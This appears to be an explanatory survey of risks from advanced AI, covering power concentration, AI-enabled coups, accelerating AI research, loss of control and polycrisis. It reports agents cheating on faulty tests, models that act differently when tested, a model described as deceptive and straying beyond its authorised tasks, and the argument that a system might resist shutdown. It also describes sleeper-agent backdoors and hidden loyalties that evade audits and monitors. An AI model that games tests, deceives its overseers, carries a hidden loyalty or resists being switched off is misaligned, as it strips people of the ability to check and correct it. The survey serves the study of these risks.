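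Other measures try to keep human labour scarce. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people could keep wages growing even if AI were able to do everything. Slowing automation could also benefit workers substantially. Both measures mean giving up output, and the loss from slowing automation grows over time. They also put a country at a disadvantage if its competitors don't adopt them.

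Publicly owned computing power, or shares in AI companies held by every citizen, falls between the two approaches. Either provides an income that doesn't depend on a yearly budget, and voting rights could give citizens some say in how the companies behave. A government could still confiscate the shares, but taking property from millions of people is harder than letting a benefit lose value to inflation. Public ownership would be easiest to establish while employers still need workers and strikes can still put pressure on a government.

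## Concentration of power

Power becomes concentrated when a few people can make decisions that affect everyone and nobody else can stop them by voting, suing or refusing to cooperate. A strike is one such refusal, and it works because employers and governments need the people who walk out.

Concentration of power differs from market concentration, in which a few firms sell most of a product. Two companies make nearly all the world's large passenger jets, yet regulators can ground their planes and courts can fine them. It also differs from income inequality, since a country with many billionaires can still vote out its government. Wealth can buy political influence, and a monopoly over an essential technology could give its owner leverage over the state. But a general can seize power even in a country with equal incomes and thousands of competing firms.

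Unchecked rulers have caused some of the worst disasters on record. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, in part because officials were afraid to report that harvests were failing. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts ranked "power centralization" among the five most severe of the 24 risks. They put the chance that it causes a catastrophe by late 2030 above 10%, even if governments and companies take practical precautions. The category also covers the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so the figure may partly reflect worries about inequality.

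### Why rulers need other people

A ruler needs people to arrest opponents, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and any of these people can refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike cut off transport, water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days, although his troops had not been defeated in battle.

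AI could weaken this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 50 people in key posts, and each has a 95% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI systems do the work of 45 of them, the chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77%. The exact figures mean little, because people watch one another and tend to join a coup that looks likely to succeed. But a plotter still gains from having fewer people who could refuse or reveal the plot.

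No army or police force could run on AI alone in 2026. Desk work is easier to automate than patrolling a city, so a ruler could probably replace many analysts, planners and clerks well before soldiers. Even a heavily automated state would depend on technicians to maintain its data centres and power lines, and those technicians could still strike. But the ruler would have far fewer people to bribe, threaten or watch.

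### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It focuses mostly on future systems that outperform people at most tasks.

One route to concentrated power is for a president or defence minister to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Many soldiers swear an oath to a constitution or a country, and under military law they are generally expected to refuse plainly illegal orders. A system that simply follows its commander has no such limit. Each replacement may look harmless because it saves money or keeps soldiers out of danger, and the leader need not break any law until the people who might have objected are gone. However, this route is fairly visible, and a legislature that approves the military budget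 can ask whose orders the new systems follow.

Hidden loyalties would avoid that scrutiny. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a model to behave normally in tests but later help them seize power, and the army could install it without knowing. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a simple version of such a model in *Sleeper Agents*. It wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A loyalty that has to hold through the confusion of a real coup would be much harder to build. Crude attempts also tend to get noticed, as happened when Grok kept bringing up South Africa in unrelated replies. The danger grows if AI systems build their successors, because a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on while few humans checked the work.

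The remaining route is exclusive access to a more capable AI, which works even if the AI has no special loyalty to anyone. A few people in a company or government could use a model far stronger than anyone else's to plan strategy, break into computers, design weapons or persuade the public. They might increase their influence legally for a long time before attempting a coup. Staff at every leading developer already have some exclusive access, because they use new models before release. The risk from this route depends on how large the lead can become, since having a slightly better model for a few weeks wouldn't be enough to overthrow a government.

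### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer's lead could grow if its models do more of the research that produces the next models. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another when its models become good enough to double its pace of progress. The follower reaches the same point three months later and doubles its pace too. By then the leader has made six months' worth of progress at the old rate, so the gap in capability has doubled even though the follower is still three months behind. If the pace had risen tenfold instead, the gap would be two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

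In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, one threshold concerns research that could rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". Anthropic currently tests for it only in AI research, and it can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

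Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since they may also have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

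Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

METR based its own assessment of Anthropic on broader evidence. Its staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR tentatively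 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress or tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Progress on messier work, which is harder to grade, may also have been slower.

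METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But it found no shortage of data or computing power that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the redactions also show how a company could gain a lead that the public can't measure.

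On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on expected acceleration. However, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

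Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the change. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

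These results mostly compare Anthropic with its own past, so they don't show that it is progressing faster than its rivals. If OpenAI and Google are speeding up equally, the whole field could advance faster without any change in who leads it.

### Can one developer stay ahead?

Nobody had a commanding lead in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models of similar strength, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that competition from open models keeps prices down. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen quickly, so a newspaper or a small country can soon afford abilities that only a leading developer had the year before.

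The cost of developing the strongest model has risen. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing power, while its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue, though Anthropic's revenue has been growing very fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had also raised $141 billion. Very few newcomers could raise that much, so the group of companies developing the strongest models can shrink even while access to last year's abilities is cheap.

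Open-weight models have two further limits as a check on concentrated power. Their developers can stop releasing them, and being some months behind the leading models matters more if AI research accelerates, as in the example of the two companies.

Dependence on scarce chips also helps to concentrate power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. A government that controls this supply could stop a reckless developer from expanding, but it could also decide which countries and companies may have advanced AI. Bales notes that a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, already develop most of the leading models.

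The law also limits power by letting courts block unlawful orders, competition authorities break up monopolies and voters remove leaders. But courts are slow, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon, and a ruling has no effect unless people carry it out. If AI removes the need for human cooperation, it also weakens laws that depend on officials refusing to break them.

A permanent lead for one company looks unlikely under the conditions of late 2026, but it becomes more likely if AI research keeps accelerating and the leading companies keep their methods secret. Competition protects much better against exclusive access than against the other two routes. A president who wants obedient AI officials could buy a good enough system even in a competitive market, and a hidden loyalty in a widely used model could be dangerous even if a rival's model were equally capable.

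### Losing influence without a coup

Some people think that inequality matters here mainly because it makes tyranny easier. They argue that even great inequality need not stop moral and political progress as long as elections and the rule of law survive. Powerful people have often extended rights to groups with little bargaining power, and Britain accepted heavy costs to end its slave trade. AI could also make the world so much richer that voters could redistribute part of the gains and leave almost everyone better off.

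Bales describes how inequality could threaten those institutions. Inequality makes a place in the elite more valuable, so more people compete for one, and those who fail may try to overthrow the people at the top with support from an angry public. The resulting unrest can weaken the state. An authoritarian who then took over could use AI to build a much stronger state.

But people can also lose their influence while every institution formally remains in place. Suppose three AI companies pay 60% of a country's taxes in equal shares. If one of them threatens to leave, the government could lose a fifth of its revenue, which may worry ministers more than a protest by a million people who pay no tax and whose work nobody needs. The companies break no law, elections take place on time, and there is no single moment when soldiers could intervene by refusing an order. Bales points out that wealthy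 people who can pay for private hospitals and guarded neighbourhoods feel less of the harm that AI causes and may be slower to act against it.

Governments that live on oil money need less from their citizens, and many, including Saudi Arabia's, are autocratic. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its taxpayers, if those institutions already exist. The analogy to AI is imperfect because Norway still needs its people as nurses, engineers and soldiers, whereas AI might eventually do those jobs as well.

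The same thing could happen between countries. A state whose ministries, banks and hospitals run on foreign models might follow the supplier's wishes because losing access would do too much damage. Bales adds that developing countries may suffer most if labour loses value, since many depend heavily on demand for their workers.

Either path could be an existential catastrophe if it lasted. Bales suggests that early advantages may grow over time, because those with the best access to AI can use it to gain more power, while disinformation and weakened institutions make it harder to stop them. Bales offers this as a possibility to investigate, and it has never happened on a global scale.

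### Safeguards and what they assume

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules for AI companies and governments, along with technical measures to enforce them. Anthropic's policy contains a similar proposal to restrict insiders. Each measure works only under certain conditions:

| Safeguard | How it would help | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that refuse to help with a coup | Restores a check that soldiers and officials used to provide | Developers can make the refusal reliable, and nobody can secretly retrain the system |
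| Audits for hidden loyalties | Finds a disloyal model before an army or ministry installs it | Auditors can detect behaviour that a model hides in tests, and they examine the version in actual use |
| Limits on insiders, including the chief executive | Stops a few people from using the strongest models without oversight | Someone in the company can say no to its leaders |
| Several suppliers for military and government AI | Prevents one compromised system from controlling everything | The suppliers don't share the same underlying model or the same flaw |
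| Access to the strongest models for legislatures, courts and other outside bodies | Reduces the advantage of exclusive access | These bodies have the skill and computing power to use them, and don't misuse them |

Anthropic recommends that, once AI greatly accelerates research, developers should be able to stop even their chief executives from getting around the rules on internal use. It recommends this for the whole industry but declines to commit to it unilaterally. It does plan to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. This depends on the searching AI being trustworthy. If it came from the same family of models as the system under suspicion, one hidden loyalty could compromise both AIs.

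The company's ownership structure may provide another check. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of its board. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Ordinary shareholders could not outvote the founders on those matters, so restraining the founders would depend largely on whether the trustees and employees stood up to them.

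Competition can also lead companies to abandon voluntary safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic does promise to follow some of its recommendations for the whole industry if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

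A law could bind every developer at once, but the government enforcing it might be the one planning to seize power. Rules for government AI would therefore need to be enforced by people the head of government can't easily dismiss, such as judges and members of the opposition. In a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim to be acting lawfully, and few people would want a military AI system to decide which is right. It might be more practical to have a narrower rule that the system must reject any change to its own chain of command until several independent offices have approved it.

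## Loss of human control

Loss of control differs from a successful coup in that it leaves no human in charge. Official definitions set different thresholds for it. Under the EU's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), people lose control when they can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a definition that also requires there to be no clear way to regain control. If an AI agent ignored its operators for a day until engineers cut its power, that could count as loss of control under the EU's definition but not under the one Bengio and colleagues use.

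People can lose control suddenly, to an AI system that works against them, or gradually, as they hand over more and more decisions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out separate steps to catastrophe and to permanent disempowerment. A catastrophe happens only if harmful effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and recovery fails. Disempowerment can happen without a disaster if people hand authority to AI and then lose every realistic way to take it back. In both cases, evidence for one step isn't evidence for the next.

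### How a system can acquire the wrong aim

A system's "aim" here means the outcome its actions reliably promote, whether or not the system is conscious or hostile. Developers can't write an aim directly into a large model. Instead, they reward some outputs and penalise others, and training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded ones.

Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which boats earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a spot where it could circle and hit the same three targets over and over, and it never finished the race.

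A program can learn the wrong aim even from a sensible reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. They couldn't have spotted the problem from its behaviour during training, because reaching the end had always meant getting the coin.

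### Why many aims make power useful

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the consequences of gaining power over people.

Power is useful to an AI system for almost any aim it might have. If a system aims to keep a website online, for example, money, extra servers and backup copies of itself would all help. Staying switched on would help too, since the site might fail without the system. A plan that prevents people from switching the system off may therefore work better than one that lets them, and the system could choose that plan without fearing death. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence" because different aims lead to the same means.

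Carlsmith gives a simple example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the playing area.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that may not hold for every system. Imagine an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity only to town A. It might plan cleverly to do this without ever considering taking over more computers, perhaps because training had penalised every visible attempt to gain power. Carlsmith thinks it would be great news if this proved easy to achieve. It is difficult because the system would have to understand that power would help and still ignore every plan to seize it.

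Carlsmith argues that whether an agent seeks power depends on its abilities, objectives and circumstances, as well as on whether it can plan. Most people can plan but don't try to take over the world. Their restraint is weak evidence about how an AI system that could succeed would behave, because an ordinary person who tried to seize a country would almost certainly fail and go to prison.

### Carlsmith's six premises

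Carlsmith divided the argument for existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The probabilities below are from 2021. Each assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
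| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

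Premises 3 and 5 have the lowest probabilities. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power in any possible situation. He was less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets.

On premise 5, $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far from the defeat of humanity. Bales studies this step separately in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assuming that AI systems gain substantial power and asking whether humans would then lose theirs. If premises 3 and 5 each had a probability of 60%, the overall probability would rise from about 5% to about 12%.

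In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Progress since then is mostly relevant to the first two premises, because companies now compete to sell AI agents that carry out long plans. If those two premises were certain, Carlsmith's original figures for the other four would give an overall estimate of about 10%.

### The trouble with multiplying guesses

The estimate depends partly on how many premises the argument has. People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the estimate. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%, even if the twelve only divide the original six into smaller steps. Carlsmith recognised this problem and tried a version with three premises, which also gave about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). But he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version, so the match is weak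 support for the estimate.

It is also hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. For example, a world that had let AI systems cause $1 trillion of damage would probably be bad at controlling them, which should raise the probability of premise 5. The total is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false.

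In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith's framing may lead people to underestimate the risk. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and multiplying the probabilities of those failures can make the future look safe. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took five successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of reaching safety would be only 33%.

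A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* commented that its 5% risk estimate is far too confident, because it implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. But Rohin Shah used the same premises and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter.

Carlsmith also saw reasons the estimate might be too high. Specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people Carlsmith discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

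Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40% by using low and high figures for the premises. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate of the risk, but the premises help people see where they disagree. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy disputes premise 3, while someone who expects governments to shut down dangerous systems in time disputes premise 5.

### Evidence from current models

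Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT existed. Since then, researchers have been able to study misbehaviour in much more capable models.

Bengio and colleagues report that models are distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes a passed test less reassuring. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency, and a test would catch that tendency 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well, the chance stays at 10% after a pass. A model that recognises tests doesn't necessarily have a harmful aim to hide, however.

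Cheating by AI agents gives more direct evidence of misaligned behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. Agents were forbidden to write code just to pass the faulty test, and could report it instead. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but when they worked in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. The cause was a sentence, given only to the teams, telling them that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

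A developer who tests agents under one set of instructions could therefore badly underestimate how often they will break rules under another. The study also found that cheating can spread from one agent to another, so tests of a single agent may miss part of the problem. This behaviour falls far short of a takeover, because the agents were trying to pass a programming test, not to gain lasting power or avoid being switched off.

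In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

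This shows that a leading developer can still produce a model that behaves worse than intended, that tests can catch such a problem, and that a company will sometimes delay a product because of the results. It doesn't show that the model was seeking power, or that the tests would catch a model better at hiding its faults. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These findings make premise 3 more plausible by showing that misaligned systems can be useful enough to tempt a developer to release them. They provide much less evidence about premise 5, since none involves a system that kept power after people tried to take it away.

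### How people could lose control of obedient systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. An institution that treats people badly enough risks losing their help, so it has a reason to look after them even when no law requires it, but that reason weakens as AI replaces people in these roles.

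Imagine a power company that can't supply everyone. Data centres offer 40 cents per unit of electricity, but households can afford only 20. The company's AI system recommends selling to the data centres, and the managers agree because they would otherwise lose investors to a more profitable rival. The data centres run AI systems for firms that mostly sell to other automated firms. Every system has followed its owner's instructions, yet households lose their electricity because they no longer earn enough to outbid the data centres.

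Governments could change in a similar way. If they relied on taxes from AI, they would need their citizens' labour as little as oil-rich states do. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to serve citizens. But governments would depend less on their people as such a tax raised more money.

People also limit which ideas can survive. A belief that led its followers to stop growing food would tend to die out with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such a belief even if no one lived by it.

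Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes in one area can reinforce changes in another. Firms that profit from automation can pay for political campaigns and media that favour more of it. People who are used to leaving decisions to AI may be less likely to object when their government does the same.

### Would owners and voters stay in control?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that this process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but points out that some people would still own capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. Davidson expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. Those people seem to have little reason to give it up, especially if truthful AI advisers could warn them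 that they were losing it.

Davidson guesses that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One reply is that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. British tax officials collect customs duties in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money. Property rights also depend on the state, which may come to rely on AI systems that serve the institution and not any particular person in it. However, English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. People who hold real power usually resist losing it, which supports Davidson's view that a small elite would keep control, though everyone else would be little better off.

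Voters could resist too. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can tax assets held by AI-run companies and redistribute the money. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that free elections already coexist with great inequalities of wealth and power, and calls it "simply delusional" to expect democracies to restrain the owners of AI. That view is too pessimistic, because voters have won progressive taxes, public pensions and limits on monopolies. But they won many of these when employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers, so these victories are a poor guide to what voters could achieve without that leverage.

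AI could also strengthen citizens. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), aligned systems could represent people in lawmaking that affects them but that they can't follow. A tenant's AI system could read every proposed housing rule and object to the harmful ones, which today only a well-funded lobby can do. This would help only if legislators had to respond to the objections and the system was loyal to the tenant. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also warns that competition could force firms to replace people they would prefer to keep, and argues that the law will have to protect human participation.

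In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the theory for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, new political movements and changing attitudes to AI. People may also react long before AI does what they expect, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

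This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and Jedlička also expects that it could cause major social conflict.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system only has to do what its developer or owner wants, the power company's system counts as aligned, and households can still lose their electricity. If it also has to tell people truthfully where their choices are leading and help them protect their long-term interests, gradual disempowerment becomes much less likely.

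The most convincing version Davidson could construct falls between these. In it, about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs sell AI systems that don't seek power but flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People who refuse to use them fall behind. Davidson suspects this situation might not last, because fairly well-aligned AI systems could help researchers align their successors better.

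### Warning signs, reversibility and who could intervene

| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Deception or unauthorised actions in tests; smaller incidents in real use | AI does a growing share of the work in the economy, government and culture, and fewer people could take over from it |
| Reversibility | Possible while people can still shut the system down; very hard once it can resist | Easy at first, then more expensive each year, with no obvious last chance |
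| Who could intervene | The developer, data-centre operators and security agencies, perhaps within hours or days | Legislatures, courts, regulators and voters, over years |

Smaller failures might push people to act before a sudden loss of control. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that societies have held back from human cloning. But warnings may come too late if AI research accelerates. They may also have little effect if safer systems cost more or perform worse, because cautious developers would lose ground to reckless ones. A system with long-term aims might behave well for years and give no warning until it expected to succeed.

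The warning signs of gradual disempowerment are easier to observe but harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people and AI systems each have over the economy, culture and politics. People may be losing control if they no longer overrule AI systems they disagree with, or if nobody could do the work without them. Rising AI use alone isn't a sign of lost control, since a minister who uses AI to draft a law may still understand it and be able to reject it.

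Davidson argues that society can leave much of this problem until later, when people will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. Waiting makes sense only while the change can be reversed. Suppose a tax office introduces AI, stops hiring and loses 7% of its staff each year. After one year it could easily go back to its old methods. No single year would stand out as the time to stop, but after 20 years fewer than a quarter of the original staff would remain, and few people outside the office would know how to do the work.

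One developer can withhold a dangerous model on its own, although that doesn't stop a rival from releasing another. But a firm that keeps people in important jobs for the good of society may lose business to firms that don't. Preventing gradual disempowerment therefore depends more on rules that apply to everyone, such as the requirements for human oversight and limits on AI autonomy that Kulveit and colleagues discuss.

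Governments could also pay to keep human skills in reserve. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars in 2015, partly in case satellite navigation failed. A tax office could keep enough trained staff to work without AI, but they would need regular practice on real cases and the authority to overrule the system.

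## How the risks act on one another

A tax office whose staff can no longer work without AI is also more vulnerable to cyberattacks. If an attack shuts down its systems, nobody can collect taxes until engineers restore them. An estimate of the harm from cyberattacks that ignored this dependence would be too low.

### Four kinds of connection

- One risk can cause another. Bales suggests that AI-enabled cyberattacks could spread AI-designed weapons, since they make it harder to control the knowledge needed to build them.
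- One risk can make another worse, as dependence on AI does for the tax office. Bales also suggests that people alienated by inequality may be easier to deceive with disinformation.
- Several risks can share a driver, a condition that raises all of them at once. A company in a hurry to beat a rival may cut both its safety testing and its security budget. Less testing makes it more likely that a model misbehaves, and weaker security makes it more likely that a criminal steals it.
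- A remedy for one risk can aggravate another. A company that stores its users' conversations to catch terrorists also creates a record that a government could use to find dissidents.

Two risks can increase together because they share a cause, which is easy to mistake for one risk causing the other. Suppose thefts of AI models and accidents with AI agents both double in the same year. Better security would reduce both if people are causing the accidents with stolen models, but it would reduce only the thefts if both come from rushed development.

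A shared driver can also be technical. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that many products run on the same underlying models, so a small defect in one model can appear in every product built on it. A hospital's scheduling system and a bank's fraud detector could then fail on the same day, although neither affects the other. The paper also describes failures that spread between systems, such as a power cut that takes down the internet, which can then cause more power cuts.

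### The polycrisis model

Bales uses the word "polycrisis" for a set of harms that interact and so do more damage together than they would separately. The idea is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. Bales asks whether a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe, and begins with three assumptions about the coming decades:

- Power remains spread among many people and institutions, so nobody can safely ignore the united opposition of the rest of the world.
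- AI speeds up social change, but people can still keep up with the help of AI tools and faster institutions.
- AI agents become common, but none pursues its goal without limit, as the AI in the paperclip thought experiment does.

Bales does not argue for these assumptions, so the conclusions apply only if they hold, at least at first. As of late 2026, the assumption about pace looks the least likely to hold, because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

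The model then makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms.
2. Interactions between them will make the total much greater than the sum of the separate harms.
3. The total will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

The main argument for the second claim is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with any problem. Unrest can weaken the state, rich people can protect themselves from the damage, and disinformation can prevent agreement on what to do. Responding to one harm also uses people and money. Bales gives the example of COVID-19, which at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity.

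Two risks together can do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose a region has 1,000 spare hospital beds. A cyberattack closes a hospital and sends 700 patients elsewhere, while a disease outbreak adds another 800. The region would have enough beds for either group alone, but the two together leave 500 patients without one.

Harms can also form a loop. Disinformation might damage the economy and raise unemployment, and people who lose their jobs might become more open to disinformation. If each round adds half as much harm as the one before, the total levels off at twice the original harm, and if each adds 90% as much, it levels off at ten times. If the rounds don't shrink, the harm keeps growing until something breaks the loop.

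### How well the three claims hold up

The first claim is the easiest to accept. Attackers are exploiting more software flaws as AI finds more of them, and facial recognition has helped Chinese authorities suppress protest. But a long list of harms proves little by itself, because people can split one harm into as many as they like. Bales concedes that one could count Monday's disinformation separately from Tuesday's. Accidents should count only if AI does more damage than whatever it replaces. That could happen if AI made more mistakes but was cheap enough to use anyway, or if it made fewer mistakes but each affected far more people.

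The second claim is harder to assess, because interactions can also reduce harm. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other harms. Some harms also overlap, so two attacks that black out the same city on the same night do less than twice the damage of one. Whether the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms depends on which kind of interaction is more common, and nobody has measured that.

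Bales also sets aside most of AI's benefits, such as stronger cyber defence, better detection of disinformation and more capable governments. The paper is about futures in which things go badly wrong, where Bales expects the harms to outweigh the benefits. Bales compares this to NASA studying how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will.

This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but it undermines the second claim. Bales assesses that claim by expected harm, which averages over good outcomes as well as bad ones, so leaving out the benefits raises the average. For example, if AI helped the hospital fix its software before anyone attacked it, the hospital would have enough beds for the outbreak.

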